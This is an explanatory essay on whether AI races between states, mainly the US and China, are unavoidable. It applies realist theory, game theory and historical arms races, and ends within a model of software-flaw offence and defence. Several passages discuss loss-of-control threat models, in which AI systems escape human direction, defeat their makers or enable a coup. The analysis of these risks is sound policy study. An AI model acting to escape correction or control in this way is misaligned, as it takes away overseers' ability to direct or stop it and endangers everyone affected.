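# Are AI races between states unavoidable? Strategic stability, the balance of power and the options for restraint

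## What an AI race is and what would make it unavoidable

An AI race is a competition in which states try to develop or use more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and to do so sooner. The phrase usually refers to competition between the United States and China. Many officials and analysts say the race is unavoidable because neither government can trust the other to hold back, so neither can risk holding back itself.

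People who disagree about almost everything else in AI make this claim. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had backed a coordinated slowdown, US President Donald Trump rejected it, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the dangers of AI far more seriously than Trump does, yet in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and nobody has a means of enforcement that could change their minds. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank,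 Goldstein (2026) argues that a global pause is impossible without China, which he thinks is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead.

If states cannot help racing, then treaties, pauses and mutual limits are wasted effort, and the sensible policies left are to go faster or to slow the rival down. Amodei drew roughly that conclusion in January 2026. He dismissed a mutual stop and proposed denying autocracies advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then using the resulting lead to build more carefully. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, and he also wanted negotiations with China. The two essays do not flatly contradict each other, since the January one already allowed for a "slight moderation". Still, such a large shift in eight months suggests that his judgement depends on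 circumstances.

### Three competitions under one name

Armed forces compete to build AI into weapons, intelligence and command. Countries compete to adopt it throughout their economies. A few companies, backed by governments, compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

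The adoption race has large stakes and no finish line. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) illustrates the stakes with the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. A country that adopts late falls far behind, but this happens over decades and the country can still catch up.

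The people who urge on the AGI race see it as having something like a finish line. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the danger of such a contest to the belief that whoever gets there first could dominate the world. A first-mover advantage is the extra benefit of reaching a capability before a rival does. A decisive strategic advantage is stronger, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The paper also describes an outcome in which no one wins because humans lose control, meaning they can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The claim that racing is unavoidable matters most for AGI, because a delay of a few years could seem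 fatal to one side even though rushing could be fatal to both.

American official language blurs the difference. On 29 September, the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that Trump had ordered the term "artificial intelligence" replaced with "super intelligence". For now the new term keeps the old one's legal meaning, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). So the line "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" on the government's site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* is about AI in general. The reason given there is that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the rewards, which is a point about adoption.

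Scholars also use the word "race" loosely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) did not use a shared definition of a race, and their editors referred readers to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Scharre disputes the claim that military competition in AI is an arms race. He uses the test of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic causes. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25 percent. Scharre argues that the United States and China do not meet the spending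 criterion, though he grants that they arguably meet the others, since they are roughly comparable and each shapes its defence policy around the other. Bloomberg Government estimated US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

That figure is a share of the budget, and Wallace asked for a growth rate, but it still supports Scharre's view. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its total budget would have grown by an extra 0.7 percentage points, far less than the gap between normal growth and an arms race. The estimate is old, but in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described the contest as one over adoption.

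Most scholars agree with him about the term "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tend to reject the term for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and many prefer "technology race". They accept that a true arms race in military applications could be part of the larger competition.

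These points do not apply to the AGI race. Scharre observes that private firms make most of the investment in AI and put little of it into weapons, which is a reason to drop the word "arms" but not "race". He still sees danger in the military competition, because he expects the fear of falling behind to push armed forces to field systems before they have tested them. He thinks a broader concept, the security dilemma, describes the situation better than "arms race" does.

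### Anarchy, the security dilemma and stability

That concept is one of a few related terms from the study of international relations, and the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 illustrates them all.

Anarchy, in this field, means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not mean chaos. Britain and Germany traded heavily and their royal families were related, but no court or police force could have stepped in if one of them broke a promise about battleships. The balance of power is both the distribution of capabilities among states and their tendency to act against any state that threatens to dominate. Germany already had the strongest army on the continent when it began to build a large battle fleet in 1898. Britain responded by outbuilding it and by settling old colonial quarrels with France and Russia.

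A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is an example. Britain imported much of its food and regarded its fleet as a matter of survival, while Germany wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain hesitate to fight it. Each could describe its own programme as defensive, but each new ship frightened the other side. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own. That wiped out much of the British head start and gave Germany a reason to try harder.

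The security dilemma does not always leave a state worse off. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring it, and that the harm comes from how the rival then reacts. The severity of that reaction depends partly on the technology. One factor is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier, at a given cost, to attack and take or to defend and hold. Another is distinguishability, meaning how well outsiders can tell offensive from defensive uses, or military from civilian ones. The offensive and defensive uses of battleships were hard to tell apart, because a fleet that protects its own country's imports can also blockade another country's ports.

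Strategic stability is a condition in which no state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up rapidly in peacetime (arms-race stability). The naval race lacked arms-race stability, and its crisis stability was shaky. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, much as Britain had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The king refused, but German officers feared such an attack for years. Fisher's proposal was for a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. When a fleet can be sunk at anchor, both sides also have reason to strike first once war looks close. Nuclear powers later addressed this problem by building a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

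### Two games

Game theory can help show whether restraint could hold between two such rivals. In the games below, states A and B each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

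| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A therefore races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each if both had restrained.

The second table shows a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Some writers on AI call this game a trust dilemma.

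| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth 3 and mutual restraint 4. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it thought that even the winner of a race ran a serious risk of losing control of its own systems.

That small change makes trust matter. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. In the stag hunt, A can expect 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from racing, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2*p* and 2 + 2*p*, so racing is one point better however much A trusts B. The threshold of one half depends on these particular numbers, and a worse payoff for restraining alone would raise it, but the contrast between the two games does not depend on them.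 Rivals in a stag hunt can avoid a race by convincing each other that they will restrain, and verification (checking that others keep an agreement) helps them do so. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, good information alone does not make restraint the better choice, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

"Unavoidable" can mean that no state could act otherwise. Amodei comes close to this view when he writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", but powerful AI could be inevitable without two governments racing to build it first. In principle, a single state that could race and chooses not to would refute the claim that no state could act otherwise. Kreps and colleagues report that none of the papers in their collection accepts technological determinism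 of this kind.

A more careful version of the claim is that racing is each state's best reply to the incentives it faces. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was talking about companies when an interviewer asked why those that fear AI do not simply slow down, and he called it a collective action problem (NPR, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026). A few months earlier, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Clark and Marina Favaro had described the incentive to defect quietly from a pause as enormous, because whoever carries on could inherit the lead. That sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Yet they also wrote that they would expect Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is the preference of a player in a stag hunt. This is a company's stated preference, so it is weak evidence about what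 governments want. Still, it shows that a strong temptation to cheat can exist alongside a willingness to stop, so the claim that racing is the best reply is incomplete without specifying what the other players are doing.

Often, though, the evidence supports only the claim that racing is likely. Trump's refusal to slow down is evidence of that. So is the argument of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and now Trump's chief AI official, that backing away while other countries develop AI would be unsound strategy, which Asianet Newsable reported in *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Amodei writes that even the simplest restraints struggle to get through American politics because trillions of dollars a year are at stake. He may well be right, but that is a domestic cause, the sort Wallace excluded from his definition of an arms race, and it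 doesn't show that a rival leaves a country no choice but to race.

No amount of evidence that a race is likely establishes either of the stronger claims. Mutual racing is a stable outcome in both tables, so an observer who sees two states race cannot tell from that whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, or a stag hunt they have misread as a prisoner's dilemma. Settling this requires evidence about the payoffs, namely how much a lone racer would gain and how bad a shared race would be for both. In the naval race, someone who predicted in 1908 that Germany would build more battleships would have been right, but that would not have shown that Germany had no alternative. From 1912 Germany gave its army priority for funding and slowed its naval building, though neither defeat nor a treaty compelled it to. Germany was losing the race and had enemies on land, so this is not a model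 of mutual restraint, but it does show that a state in a very intense race had another option.

Rivals in AI also find it harder to judge each other's strength than naval rivals did before the First World War, and even those rivals made mistakes. In 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912; it had nine. Germany built those ships in known shipyards, whereas AI is software, as the think tank CNAS stressed in *The Algorithms of August* (2018) when it contrasted AI with battleships and nuclear weapons. AI does depend on physical compute, the specialised chips in data centres that train and run AI systems, but Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what a finished system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the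 same systems and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and in a crisis each might believe that it would win.

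## The realist case that rivalry forces states to race

Realists explain what states do mainly by power and fear of other states, and they have the most developed argument that rival governments cannot choose restraint. Older realists traced the struggle for power to human nature. Structural realists think anarchy is enough to cause it, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 revision guide* explains. On their view, a new president in Washington or a new leadership in Beijing would face the same pressure and respond in much the same way.

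### Waltz on states that fail to compete

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, compared states to firms in a market in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Nobody orders a firm to cut its costs, but a firm whose costs rise above its competitors' loses customers and may go bankrupt. Waltz thought states face similar pressure. Under anarchy, each has to look after itself, and those that do it badly lose territory, influence or even their independence.

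In the eighteenth century any single deputy in Poland's parliament could block legislation, and the country's army was a fraction of the size of its neighbours'. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland up between 1772 and 1795, and it disappeared from the map for more than a century. States also learn from their rivals' successes. After Prussia quickly defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, armies across Europe copied its general staff. Waltz expected rivals to become alike because each copies what works for the strongest.

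If Waltz is right, an AI race can start without any leader wanting one. Once AI helps one country to design weapons or break into networks, its rivals have to follow or accept growing weakness. This gives them a reason to keep up, but not to be first. Copying a leader usually costs less than leading, and a state that copies slowly usually has time to recover. France lost the war of 1870, reformed its army and remained a great power. Waltz himself noted that few states die. A government could follow his logic by staying a year or two behind the leader in AI and learning from the leader's mistakes. His argument supports a sprint for superintelligence only if whoever comes second will never catch up.

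### Mearsheimer on the pursuit of power

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). His theory, offensive realism, is that great powers seek as much power as they can get at one another's expense. He began with five assumptions:

1. The great powers are the main actors, and they live under anarchy.
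2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain that another will not use that ability against it.
4. States want above all to survive and to keep control of their own affairs.
5. States are rational, in that they think strategically about how to survive.

None of these assumes that states are aggressive, but together they lead states to act aggressively. A state that others could attack, that cannot be sure of their intentions and that has nobody to call for help will be afraid. Its best protection is to be stronger than anyone who might attack it. It can't know how much stronger is enough, because nobody can foresee the distribution of power ten or twenty years ahead, so it takes more power whenever the likely losses are acceptable. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review essay on the book, the political scientist Glenn Snyder called the theory "a major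 theoretical advance" but challenged its pessimism.

Mearsheimer thought that a state could be completely safe only by dominating all others, and that no state could dominate the whole world because armies have such trouble crossing oceans. He allowed one unlikely exception, a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation. People who urge a race to superintelligence believe that AI could put a state in this position.

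Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019). He starts from appeals to develop AI for everyone's good, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. If anarchy makes states compete for power, they seem unlikely to honour such a principle when doing so would weaken them relative to their rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello when they write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy. That state would have escaped the anarchy that made it afraid, which no earlier weapon has allowed any state to do.

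*Book review AI safety and security*, a LessWrong review of the anthology that contains the chapter, objects that the chapter could apply to any highly destructive weapon. This is a fair description of offensive realism, but the claim about hierarchy does not apply to every such weapon. Both superpowers acquired hydrogen bombs, and neither came to rule the other. The prospect of ending anarchy gives states a stronger motive to race than they have had before, but that prospect comes from a forecast about technology, and Mearsheimer's five assumptions do nothing to support the forecast.

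### Why good deals fail

Rivals often refuse agreements from which both would profit. Joseph Grieco explained why in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state cares about what it gains from a deal, but also about whether its partner gains more, because the partner could later use the extra strength against it. Grieco wrote the value of a deal as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is what the state gets, *W* is what its partner gets, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap. If a deal brings A a gain of 3 and B a gain of 5, A values it at 3 − 2*k* and turns it down once *k* is above 1.5. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies.

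This concern can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt above, each state got 4 from mutual restraint, while a state that raced alone got 3 and left its rival with 1. For states that care about the gap between them, mutual restraint is still worth 4 because it leaves no gap, but racing alone is now worth 3 + 2*k*. If *k* is above one half, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Two governments could agree completely about how dangerous a race is and still fail to stop, because each cares enough about being ahead.

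A mutual cap on training compute shows how this might go wrong. Both countries might be safer under it, but Chinese officials could object that it would freeze an American lead, and American officials that it would give China time to catch up. However, the formula gives no reason to race towards an outcome in which both states lose control of their systems, since neither would be ahead.

A separate obstacle is the commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger. Suppose A and B have to divide something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from a war. Next year a new technology will raise B's chance to 90 percent, and A could then expect nothing from a war. B might offer A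 a permanent share of 45, which would leave both better off than fighting now. But A has no reason to trust the offer, because next year B could take nearly everything and no court would stop it. A may therefore prefer to fight now or, if attacking is too dangerous, try to acquire the same technology at the same time.

A government that expected to reach superintelligence first could sincerely promise to share the benefits and leave its rivals alone, but those rivals would then depend on the goodwill of whoever governed that country afterwards. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. That would ease the problem, but it would come too late to prevent a race to AGI.

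### Aschenbrenner's argument for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give the country that leads in it a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expects the leader to be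 able to find and disable even a rival's nuclear forces, though other analysts dispute this.

He thinks China could win by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms, or by stealing a finished model.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each side would be tempted to break out (abandon the agreement and reach superintelligence before the other could respond) and would fear that the other was about to do so. A state that cheated on a Cold War arms treaty by building a few extra warheads would have gained little against a rival with thousands, but a lead of a few months in AI might be a great advantage if AI systems were by then rapidly improving their successors.

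The commentator Hunter Ash contrasted nuclear deterrence with superintelligence in 2026, in an argument that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes in order to rebut. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each side can hold the other's cities at risk. But people who fear superintelligence believe that making it and "firing" it are the same act. If so, a state that kept to a treaty could not retaliate against one that cheated successfully, because the contest would already be over.

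Aschenbrenner's alternative to a treaty is a large lead. He argues that with a two-year lead, the democracies could "cash in" some of it, for instance by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment to work on safety. With a two-month lead, they would have no margin and would almost certainly rush. Once ahead, the United States could enforce safety rules on everyone else, as it did when it offered help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

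A lead makes AI development safer only if the leading state is willing to give up some of it to proceed more carefully. A state that behaves as Mearsheimer describes would not do so, because it could not be sure how far behind its rival was, and every month of caution would reduce the advantage that protected it. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner also assumed that Washington would care about a safety regime, and they see little concern for one in the current administration.

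Aschenbrenner also departs from structural realism by trusting an American-led monopoly because democracies would hold it. He writes that he does not know China's intentions, and Mearsheimer would expect any state to be just as unsure about any other. But a structural realist would not give the type of government such weight, and would expect Beijing to fear an American monopoly as much as Washington fears a Chinese one. China and other states would probably combine against the leader or try to stop it.

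### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their objection in *The Manhattan Trap* on that last point. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude from these premises that racing defeats its own purpose.

If superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, a rival has strong reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence and to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. They see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely because it needs so much power, equipment and staff. Or China might believe that it could still win,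 which requires a close race. This last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who says a close race would leave no time for safety. The comfortable lead he wants would be the most likely to provoke an attack.

The United States still faces a problem whether or not Chinese espionage succeeds. If it succeeds, China keeps pace, and if it fails, China has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a state a decisive advantage. It would be worse because a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its makers. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires capability to jump too fast for rivals to copy it or interfere, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Competition also pulls money and staff away from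 that work.

The remaining danger they describe would exist even if the race went well. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China. That would make a coup much easier, and citizens would have little chance to prevent one if the government ran the project quickly and in secret.

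Katzke and Futerman therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The realist reply

A realist can accept most of this and still race. Katzke and Futerman themselves give the clearest example. In it, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds, because the 10 percent risk is smaller. A government that reasons this way will hold back only if it thinks its rival's chance of building superintelligence is smaller than its own risk of losing control. If that risk is 10 percent, it must be more than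 90 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

That is a much higher threshold than the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma imply. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. Both sets of numbers are assumptions rather than measurements, so someone who accepts the whole framework can still conclude either that a little trust is enough or that almost no realistic amount would be.

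A realist can also question what *The Manhattan Trap* assumes states want. Katzke and Futerman adopt defensive realism, in which states want security, not dominance for its own sake. They say that advocates of racing also want security. Yet they quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which goes well beyond avoiding defeat. Mearsheimer sees dominance as the best kind of security. A government that values winning highly enough may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, even when it takes the dangers seriously.

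The threat an AI race poses to liberal democracy also matters little within structural realism, because a state can survive the loss of its constitution. It is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner, who defends the race on the grounds that it protects democracy. It may not trouble the Chinese government, which already concentrates power.

People who start from the same theory disagree about the danger of war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* imagines two power-maximising states, a Hegemon and a Challenger, both trying to develop AGI. It concludes that AGI would not greatly raise the chance of conflict, provided that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend. Because this conclusion assumes alignment, it does not address loss of control, the outcome that Katzke and Futerman worry about most.

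*The Manhattan Trap* still supports an important point, though a narrower one than its title suggests. Belief in a decisive advantage raises the risks of racing as well as the reward, so that belief alone cannot settle whether states must race. Katzke and Futerman agree with the realists that states will race if they expect their rivals to, but disagree with them about whether a rival could ever offer enough reassurance.

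### Racing or only wariness

Mearsheimer's assumptions clearly give states a reason to be wary, but it is less clear that they give states a reason to race. Pashakhanlou argues in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the theory's own logic does not produce the brutal world it describes. The weak step is the one from uncertainty to fear. A state that cannot rule out an attack does not have to plan as though one were probable. A rational state would also take into account that seeking more power could make it less safe by alarming others.

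Realists disagree about whether rivalry forces states to race. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, explains that all structural realists expect states to rely on themselves and therefore to build up power, but that they differ over whether states stop once they have enough. Waltz thought that states seek at least their own survival, and that a state which grows too strong usually drives others to combine against it. He also denied that his theory could predict a particular country's policy. China's expected behaviour is also open to dispute. E-IR's *Offensive Realism and the Rise of China* argues that a China facing India and Japan as well as American forces will probably show restraint, and may even want to cooperate with the United States.

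States under anarchy have often declined to race. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union, spent years on nuclear weapons research before giving up the idea and signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967 and did not build more when the Soviet Union passed that number around 1970 and went on to about 1,600. The United States kept adding warheads by putting several on individual missiles, but it let a bitter rival overtake it on the most visible measure of the race.

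Realists have sensible explanations for both cases. Sweden probably expected American help in a war. The United States already had a secure second strike, so more launchers would have added little. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would remove that reason to stop, because no quantity of older weapons would protect a country that came second. But these arguments all rest on claims about allies, weapons and how much is enough, which do not follow from anarchy alone. The United States was under the same anarchy in 1963, when it was adding missiles by the hundred, and in 1967, when it stopped.

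## The realist case that racing depends on conditions

Defensive realists agree that anarchy makes states fearful, but they do not think this fear always leads to a race. Anarchy did not change between 1963 and 1967, so they look for things that did, such as the weapons available and what each side knew about the other.

### Jervis's four worlds

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why, if anarchy is so dangerous, "are we not all dead?" He answered that the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, depending on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether offensive weapons and policies can be distinguished from defensive ones.

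Robert Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first, which mainly affects arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If 50 cents is enough and A spends an extra $100 million, B can restore its security with $50 million, A can answer with $25 million, and the additions shrink until they total about $200 million. If each side needs $1.20 for every dollar, the additions go from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million and keep growing. The second question, which matters most in a crisis, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

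Defensive weapons are easiest to identify when they cannot move. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, and Russia's different railway gauge hindered invading trains without threatening anyone. Tanks are harder to classify. They led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a well-placed French armoured reserve could have cut off the advance. Jervis admitted that no simple definition separates offensive from defensive weapons. But when states can tell the two apart, peaceful ones can recognise one another by the weapons they buy and get some warning when a rival starts arming for an attack.

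The two conditions produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | "Doubly dangerous": arms races are likely, and the incentive to strike first can turn a crisis into a war. | A security dilemma remains, but states of similar strength can often both be safe without racing. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

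Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right box, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Leaders remembered Prussia's quick victories and expected the next war to be short, so they armed heavily, and once war seemed likely they hurried to move first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis believed the powers could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood this.

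He also thought that the security dilemma depends most on how badly a state fares if it shows restraint and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does, even if it trusts that rival little. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States was in this position. Supporters said that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree in much the same way about whether a state could survive coming second in developing superintelligence.

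### Motives and costly signals

How much a state fears a rival's weapons depends partly on what it thinks the rival wants. Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, adds information about a rival's motives to the material conditions that Jervis described. Some states want only to keep what they have, while others, which he calls greedy, want to expand. In an article for GW Research (2011), Glaser gave the example of American hawks and doves in the Cold War, who looked at the same Soviet forces but disagreed about Soviet motives. Hawks thought the Soviet Union was greedy, so they wanted more American weapons to deter it. Doves thought it was largely frightened, so they wanted policies that would calm it.

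Glaser thinks racing can be a state's best option when not racing would be more dangerous. But he argues that three major arms races left the states that chose them less secure than the alternatives would have: Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's naval race with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to put several warheads on each missile. In 2011 he was fairly optimistic about the United States and China, because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons made both countries easy to defend. People who expect superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence would say that this advantage might not last.

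A state proves little by announcing that it is peaceful, because an aggressor would say the same. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) studied costly signals, which are steps that a peaceful state is willing to take and an aggressive one is not. Giving up a weapon that is useful mainly for conquest might be one.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used a version of Kydd's model that shows how this works. Two states choose whether to cooperate, first over something small and then over something more important. Each knows its own motives but not the other's. Their payoffs in the second round are:

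| | Peaceful state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperating rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, the size of the stakes. Suppose each state thinks the other has a 25 percent chance of being peaceful. An aggressive state that cooperates in the first round to look peaceful loses *s* whatever its rival does. In return, it has a 25 percent chance of fooling a peaceful rival into cooperating in the second round, where exploiting that rival is worth 2. The average gain is 0.5, so an aggressive state will bluff only if *s* is below 0.5.

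A peaceful state's rival has a 25 percent chance of being peaceful too. If the state cooperates, it gains *s* when the rival is peaceful and loses *s* when it is not, so it loses half of *s* on average. Cooperating also gives it a 25 percent chance of reaching mutual cooperation in the second round. That chance is worth 0.5 on average, so the state will cooperate as long as *s* is below 1. When *s* is between 0.5 and 1, only peaceful states cooperate, so cooperation is convincing evidence that a state is peaceful.

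Kydd concluded that two peaceful states can always find stakes of the right size, however little they trust each other. But with these payoffs, the range of suitable stakes shrinks quickly as trust falls. If each thinks the other has only a 10 percent chance of being peaceful, *s* has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. Offensive realists object that in practice a signal will nearly always be either too risky for a frightened peaceful state or small enough for an aggressor to fake.

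Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, and the results partly supported both sides. Peaceful players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model implied, and low initial trust made cooperation harder, contrary to the model. Laboratory players have far less to lose than governments, so leaders may well be even more cautious.

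### Where AI belongs

AI does not fit neatly into any one of Jervis's categories. Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a particular weapon. If armed forces use much the same algorithms as businesses, he expected advances to spread quickly and first-mover advantages to be hard to keep. He thought systems with purely military uses would probably spread more slowly. Jervis's framework is therefore best applied first to a single capability, and tools that find flaws in software are a good test.

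A tool that searches a program for flaws produces the same list whether the user intends to repair the program or break into it. A government that wants only to protect its hospitals and power stations therefore has reason to build the same tool as an aggressor, and outsiders can't easily tell the two governments apart. This poor distinguishability puts the tool in the top row of the table.

The column depends partly on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled attackers and defenders searching the same software for flaws. An attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If the software has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender *D*, the attacker can expect to have

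*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws. Take a program with 10 flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. But it falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten. The attacker gains at first because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, and loses later because there are few left that the defender has not found. A richer attacker does not escape this. If it finds all ten flaws but the defender has found eight, it has only two to use.

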